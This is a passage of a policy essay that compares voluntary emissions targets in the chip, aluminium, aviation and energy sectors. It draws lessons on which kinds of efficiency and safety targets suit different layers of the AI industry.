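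A 10% cut in total emissions was harder than it sounds because the industry was growing fast. Bartos and his co-authors modelled what each region would emit in 2010 if nobody controlled the gases. The cut each region needed from that level was 1 − (0.9 × emissions in 1995 ÷ uncontrolled emissions in 2010).

| Region | Emissions in 1995 (million tonnes of carbon equivalent) | Uncontrolled emissions in 2010 | Cut needed to meet the goal |
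|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.48 | 8.47 | 84% |
| Japan | 3.62 | 7.85 | 59% |
| Europe | 0.55 | 2.75 | 82% |
| Taiwan | 0.29 | 5.84 | 95% |
| South Korea | 0.41 | 3.04 | 88% |
| All five | 6.34 | 27.95 | 80% |

The model uses 1995 as the baseline everywhere, so it overstates the task for Taiwan and South Korea. Still, although similar equipment made emissions comparable, the same 10% goal required much more of the United States than of Japan, which already had a large industry in 1995.

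### What the first goal achieved

The council's members easily beat their goal, cutting emissions by 32%, according to *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011), an announcement from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. A 32% cut from the model's 1995 figure would leave about 4.3 million tonnes, 85% below the forecast for 2010 without controls. That forecast predates the 2008 recession, so the real gap was probably smaller, but still large.

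Czerniak, in *Etch Abatement Needed at 200mm Fabs to Meet WSC Goals for 2020*, credits two changes. Factories switched to NF3, a cleaning gas that breaks down readily inside the equipment, and installed abatement devices, which destroy leftover gas in the exhaust. Czerniak's employer, Edwards, sells such devices, but other industry accounts name the same two measures.

Similarity helped these fixes spread. Fabs in different countries bought equipment from many of the same suppliers, so a supplier that improved its cleaning process could sell the improvement around the world. Chipmakers also shared techniques freely because they did not compete on how they handled waste gas.

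Companies had some reason to fine-tune their processes even without the goal, because doing so could save gas and time. But a company that pays nothing to release a gas gains nothing by paying for abatement devices to destroy it. The devices are therefore the best evidence that the goal changed what companies did, although some companies may have installed them to discourage regulation.

The size of the achievement is less certain, because companies mostly estimated their emissions by applying standard factors to the amount of gas they used. *Quantifying Aluminum and Semiconductor Industry Perfluorocarbon Emissions from Atmospheric Measurements* (Kim, Fraser and colleagues, 2014) checked the estimates against measurements of the gases in the air. Chip factories and aluminium smelters both emit CF4 and a related gas, C2F6, but in different proportions, so the researchers could work out each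 industry's share of the total.

In an invented example, smelters emit 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for every tonne of CF4, and chip factories emit equal amounts of the two gases. If the measurements imply 10 tonnes of CF4 and 1.9 of C2F6, smelters must have emitted 9 tonnes of the CF4 and chip factories 1, because any other split would give the wrong amount of C2F6.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the chip industry had probably underestimated its emissions between 1990 and 2010. The reported 32% cut could still be right if companies missed the same share of their emissions every year, but not if that share grew. Fabs are also less alike than they look. The EPA says their emissions depend on the gas used, the brand of equipment, the number of production steps and each company's own settings.

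### Two more goals for the same industry

*Modelling China's Semiconductor Industry Fluorinated Compound Emissions* (Bartos, Kshetry and Burton, 2007) reports that in 2007 the council's original members still intended to keep their total emissions at or below the 2010 level until 2020. In 2011 the council instead announced that members would adopt best practices in new factories, which they expected to cut emissions per square centimetre of wafer by 30% between 2010 and 2020. The new goal covered China, which had joined the council, and factories that members' companies ran in other regions, but it no longer limited total emissions.

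The World Semiconductor Council (2019) reported that by 2018 emissions per unit of wafer area had fallen by 18% while total emissions had risen by 18%, which implies that wafer production grew by about 44% (1.18 ÷ 0.82). According to the European industry association ESIA, the final cut in emissions per unit area was 22.9% (*Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic*, 2021), which means the industry missed its target by about a quarter.

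| Period | Metric | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2010 | Total emissions | At least 10% below the baseline | 32% lower |
| 2010 to 2020 | Emissions per square centimetre of wafer | 30% lower | 22.9% lower |
| 2022 to 2030 | PFC reduction rate | 85%, up from 82.6% | Due in 2030 |

The council explained in 2019 that chips had become more complex, which sometimes required more gas and different gases, and that measurement rules had changed. The measurement explanation is plausible, because a rule change in the United States raised estimated emissions after 2013, according to *Emission Trends in Electronics Manufacturing*. The easy fixes had also already been made. Czerniak identified etching in older fabs as the main remaining problem, because many of them had no abatement devices for it. Adding equipment to an old, crowded factory costs more than designing it into a new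 one.

European companies did much better over the same decade. They cut total emissions by 42% and emissions per unit of production by 54%, according to Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%*. Their measure of production may differ from the council's, and their factories may make different chips. Even so, the best performer's example did not bring the whole industry up to its target. The European association publicised its results while the EU was reviewing its law on these gases, so its members may also have been responding to the prospect of regulation.

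The target for 2030 is hard to interpret. The "reduction rate" appears to be the share of potential emissions that factories prevent. If so, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4% to 15%, a cut of about 14% over eight years. Growth of 16% in the use of these gases would cancel that reduction. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) reports that chip sales rose by 26% in 2025, led by demand for AI. Sales are measured in money, so they are a poor measure of wafer area, but the rise suggests that gas use is growing.

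The council's promise to report progress has weakened as well. The World Semiconductor Council (2025) said it "will periodically publish" progress towards the 2030 goal. A year later, the council said only that it "aims to share" that progress. The three metrics also make it hard for outsiders to follow one trend from 1995 to 2030.

None of these goals covers the electricity that chip factories buy. Emissions from that electricity and other purchased energy rose from 22.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2015 to 39.9 million in 2024 at the manufacturers tracked by the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a database from the European think tank interface. The council is considering a broader goal that would include these emissions. A separate group of chip companies, organised by the trade association SEMI, has a non-binding ambition to use only low-carbon electricity by 2030 in Europe and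 the Americas and by 2040 in Asia. Even identical factories can need different dates if they are connected to different grids.

### Factories outside the club

A group can meet its target while the problem moves elsewhere. The council's members accounted for 89% of the industry's PFC emissions in 1995. Bartos and colleagues projected that, without controls, the share from factories outside the member regions would rise from 11% to between 19% and 28% by 2010.

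This shift made the members' task easier. In the model's main scenario, the United States had to avoid 7.2 million tonnes of emissions in 2010. In a scenario where more production moved to Asia, it had to avoid only 4.4 million, because emissions had moved to another country's total, though no American factory had become cleaner. If the five members had tried to bring world emissions down to their target by themselves, they would have needed to cut 28.8 million tonnes from a total of 27.95 million, which is impossible.

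China was the most important outsider until it joined the council in 2006, at first without a target. Bartos and colleagues estimated in 2007 that its uncontrolled emissions could reach 6.8 to 15 million tonnes by 2020, compared with 4.3 million for all five original members combined if they kept to their limit. A 1995 baseline would have been unworkable for China, which had barely started making chips then. Bartos and colleagues calculated that a 10% cut from 2005 levels would hold China to 0.9 million tonnes, about the same as an average original member.

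The council had an unusual advantage in attracting newcomers. It was mainly a trade forum, and a region could join only if it had no tariffs on chips or planned to remove them quickly. Companies therefore had commercial reasons to belong that were unrelated to the gases. An AI regime has no similar attraction yet, and Google, Meta and every Chinese developer have stayed out of the Paris Declaration. Customers can also switch to a developer outside the regime much faster than a chipmaker can build a factory abroad.

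### Aluminium smelters

Aluminium producers have set targets for some of the same gases. A smelter passes a strong electric current through a molten bath in which alumina, the raw material, is dissolved. If the alumina runs low, the voltage jumps and the bath gives off CF4 and C2F6. This "anode effect" also wastes electricity and disrupts production, so feeding in alumina more evenly saves money and reduces emissions.

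The International Aluminium Institute, the industry's trade body, adopted a voluntary goal of cutting these emissions by 80% per tonne of aluminium between 1990 and 2010. It reported meeting the goal early and set another, to halve the 2006 rate by 2020. Smelters use the same basic process everywhere, so producers could easily agree on a metric and copy each other's fixes. But they had a good reason to make many of the improvements anyway, so the target itself probably caused much less than an 80% cut.

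Aluminium production also moved, as chip production had. By 2010 Chinese smelters made 39% of the world's aluminium, according to *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6)*. The industry estimated that these smelters released 1,400 tonnes of CF4 and 60 tonnes of C2F6 a year, which together have the warming effect of about 11 million tonnes of CO2. The measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that actual emissions were higher.

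### Goals for whole economies

Energy-efficiency goals for entire economies, by contrast, combine steel mills, farms, offices and homes in one number. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies including China, Japan and the United States, aims to cut its energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 45% between 2005 and 2035. That is about 2% a year, the same rate as ICAO's fuel-efficiency goal. The APEC goal is also aspirational, since APEC never divided it among its members.

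At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, governments called for the world to double its annual rate of energy efficiency improvement by 2030. The decision gives no baseline, but in a separate pledge, more than 100 countries described the change as a rise from about 2% a year to over 4%.

APEC's energy analysts have projected that the group will reach its goal before 2035. The world is far behind the COP28 goal. The IEA estimated that global energy intensity improved by about 1% in 2024 and 1.8% in 2025. APEC's better prospects do not prove that its members have better policies, because energy intensity can fall without any factory or office becoming more efficient.

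Suppose an economy has just two sectors, steel and software. Steel uses 10 units of energy for each unit of output, and software uses 1. These rates stay the same, but software grows while steel shrinks.

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output | 50 | 40 |
| Software output | 50 | 80 |
| Energy used by steel | 500 | 400 |
| Energy used by software | 50 | 80 |
| Total energy ÷ total output | 550 ÷ 100 = 5.5 | 480 ÷ 120 = 4.0 |

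Energy intensity falls by 27% even though no plant has improved. It would still fall by 24% if every steel mill and software company became 5% less efficient. If the economy closed its steel mills and imported steel instead, its energy intensity would fall further, but the energy use would move abroad.

Analysts can correct for this by calculating what intensity would have been if each sector had kept its original share of output. In the example, that figure stays at 5.5. The correction requires data on each sector, which is roughly what a sectoral agreement would have collected from the start. AI developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company's customers ask for fewer videos and more short text answers, its energy per request will fall even if its models and chips don't improve.

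### What similarity cannot explain

Aviation seriously challenges the idea that similarity makes targets work. Airlines fly similar aircraft on nearly identical fuel and agree on how to measure efficiency, yet ICAO's own modellers expect them to miss the 2% goal. The chip industry gives even clearer evidence, because the same companies beat one target and then missed the next, although their equipment had not become less similar.

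People may credit technical similarity with the effects of other conditions that often accompany it. Small groups can negotiate more easily and notice who is missing. Outsiders may be able to observe the result, which makes false reports riskier. Participants may also benefit from the improvement themselves, for example by saving fuel.

| Case | Similar equipment | Few participants | Outsiders can observe results | Private benefit | Outcome |
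|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip gases to 2010 | Yes | Five associations | Partly | Some | Beat the goal |
| Chip gases, 2010 to 2020 | Yes | Six associations | Partly | Less | Missed the goal |
| Aluminium gases to 2010 | Yes | A moderate number of companies | Partly | High | Reported meeting the goal early |
| Aviation's 2% goal | Yes | No, 193 states | Yes | High | Expected to miss the goal |
| Nuclear summit pledges | No | 53 countries | Often | Varied | Kept most pledges |

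Five cases can't settle the matter, especially as the targets differed in difficulty, but they suggest that technical similarity helps mainly with measurement and with spreading a fix that already exists. It does not supply the fix or a reason to pay for it. The nuclear summits, whose pledges could be checked one by one, worked even though their participants were not technically similar.

A voluntary target probably adds most where participants have overlooked an improvement that would benefit them, or where an improvement is cheap enough to make for the sake of their reputation. Chipmakers' efforts to cut emissions before 2010 seem to fit the second case. Airlines benefit from burning less fuel, but they have known this for decades and have already made most of the cheap improvements, so meeting a target requires expensive ones. Aluminium producers in 1990 had more unused savings than airlines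 do.

The ability to measure progress mattered less in these cases than one might expect. Chipmakers reported success based on rather weak data, while airlines expect to miss a target they can measure well. Poor measurement may even make a voluntary target easier to meet on paper, which is a reason to improve measurement rather than to choose targets that nobody can check.

### Which AI targets fit which participants

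"AI" covers very different products, so a single target for all of them would have the same problem as an economy-wide energy goal. The four conditions apply differently to each layer of the industry. In the table, an outcome target sets a measured result, unlike a process target.

| Layer | Similar? | Few participants? | Can outsiders observe results? | Private benefit | Efficiency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
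| AI chips | Fairly | Yes | Yes, by testing a chip | High for efficiency | Outcome | Neither |
| Data centres | Fairly | No | Yes, with meter readings | High for efficiency, lower for security | Outcome | Process |
| Frontier models | Partly | Yes | Only with the developer's help | High for efficiency, mixed for safety | Process | Process |
| AI in medicine | Within one task | No | Yes, if hospitals follow patients | Moderate | Neither | Outcome, for one task at a time |
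| AI in banking | Within one task | No | Regulators can, the public mostly can't | High for fraud, lower for fair lending | Neither | Process |
| AI in transport | Within one type of vehicle | For driverless cars, fairly few | Yes, for crashes | High | Neither | Outcome |

AI chips come closest to meeting the conditions for an outcome target on efficiency. A few companies design most of them, and an independent laboratory can buy a chip and measure how much energy it uses on a standard workload. But buyers already demand efficient chips because electricity is expensive and scarce, so a target might add almost nothing. A safety target would suit chips poorly because the same chip can run a harmless model or a dangerous one.

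Data centres also suit an outcome target for efficiency, provided that negotiators adjust it for climate and pair it with a limit on total electricity use. Operators buy similar cooling equipment, and a reviewer can read a meter. For safety, the task is to protect the models stored there from theft. A process target, such as a yearly independent break-in test, suits this task better than a count of thefts, which would reward poor monitoring, as other incident counts do.

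Frontier models are similar in some ways that make a shared target easier to set. Developers train them by related methods, run them on similar chips and soon copy one another's techniques. But the models differ in their tools, harnesses and customers, and efficiency improves too fast and too unpredictably for a fixed numerical target. A process target, under which developers measure and publish energy per completed task using common rules, is more realistic. Those measurements would also provide the data for a later outcome target, much as chipmakers first had to agree on how to estimate their emissions.

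For safety, developers could commit to testing every frontier model with an agreed method before its first substantial internal use. This is practical because there are few such companies, and they have some private interest in avoiding a public disaster, though less in announcing that a profitable model is dangerous. An outcome target, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on safeguards, would have to wait until different laboratories could get the same result for the same model.

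Similarity also creates a risk for AI safety that it did not create for chipmaking gases. If developers train their models on similar data and copy one another's safeguards, the same method of attack may work against many models. A regime that pushed every company towards the best performer's approach could make this worse. Reviewers should therefore require the same tests of everyone but let each company choose how to pass them.

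AI developers would probably share safety methods less freely than chipmakers shared ways to destroy waste gas, because a safeguard may depend on how a company trains its models. Cooperation among rivals can also raise competition-law problems. The World Semiconductor Council records that antitrust lawyers attended its whole 2026 meeting, a precaution AI companies could easily copy.

In medicine, banking and transport, an efficiency target for computing makes little sense. A hospital AI system that uses twice as much electricity to read a scan but finds more tumours is probably worth the extra energy, and computing is a small part of what the hospital does. Safety targets can work better in these fields than for frontier models, because people already know what harm looks like in each field.

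Measurements of AI systems need to be made on similar cases to be comparable. Suppose one system reads 1,000 scans from volunteers without symptoms, 10 of whom have cancer, and misses 2 of the cancers. Another reads 1,000 scans from patients with symptoms, 40 of whom have cancer, and misses 4. The second system misses twice as many cancers per 1,000 scans, but it finds 90% of the cancers present, compared with 80% for the first. An international target would therefore have to specify the task, the patients and the measure. Some cancers may also be easier to find in patients with symptoms, so the fairest comparison would give both systems the same scans.

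A bank gains directly from catching fraud, so its interests mostly align with a fraud target. It has less reason to notice when its model wrongly refuses loans, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show they would have repaid. Fair lending laws also differ between countries. A process target to test lending models for unequal treatment, with results open to the regulator, is more suitable than a single international limit.

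For driverless cars, crashes per million kilometres is a natural intensity metric, though reviewers would have to compare similar roads. Deaths are too rare to use alone. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million kilometres. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres in a year would most likely record no deaths that year, whether it was twice as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous. Reviewers could tell the difference sooner if the target covered all injury crashes.

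Negotiators can make participants more similar by defining the group more narrowly. Targets for AI that reads breast scans or drives taxis are easier to measure than targets for all medical or transport AI. But a narrower group excludes more companies, and some may describe their products differently to stay out. The chip industry dealt with a related problem by extending its second goal to members' factories in other regions. An AI regime could similarly cover every product that performs the task, whatever its developer calls it.
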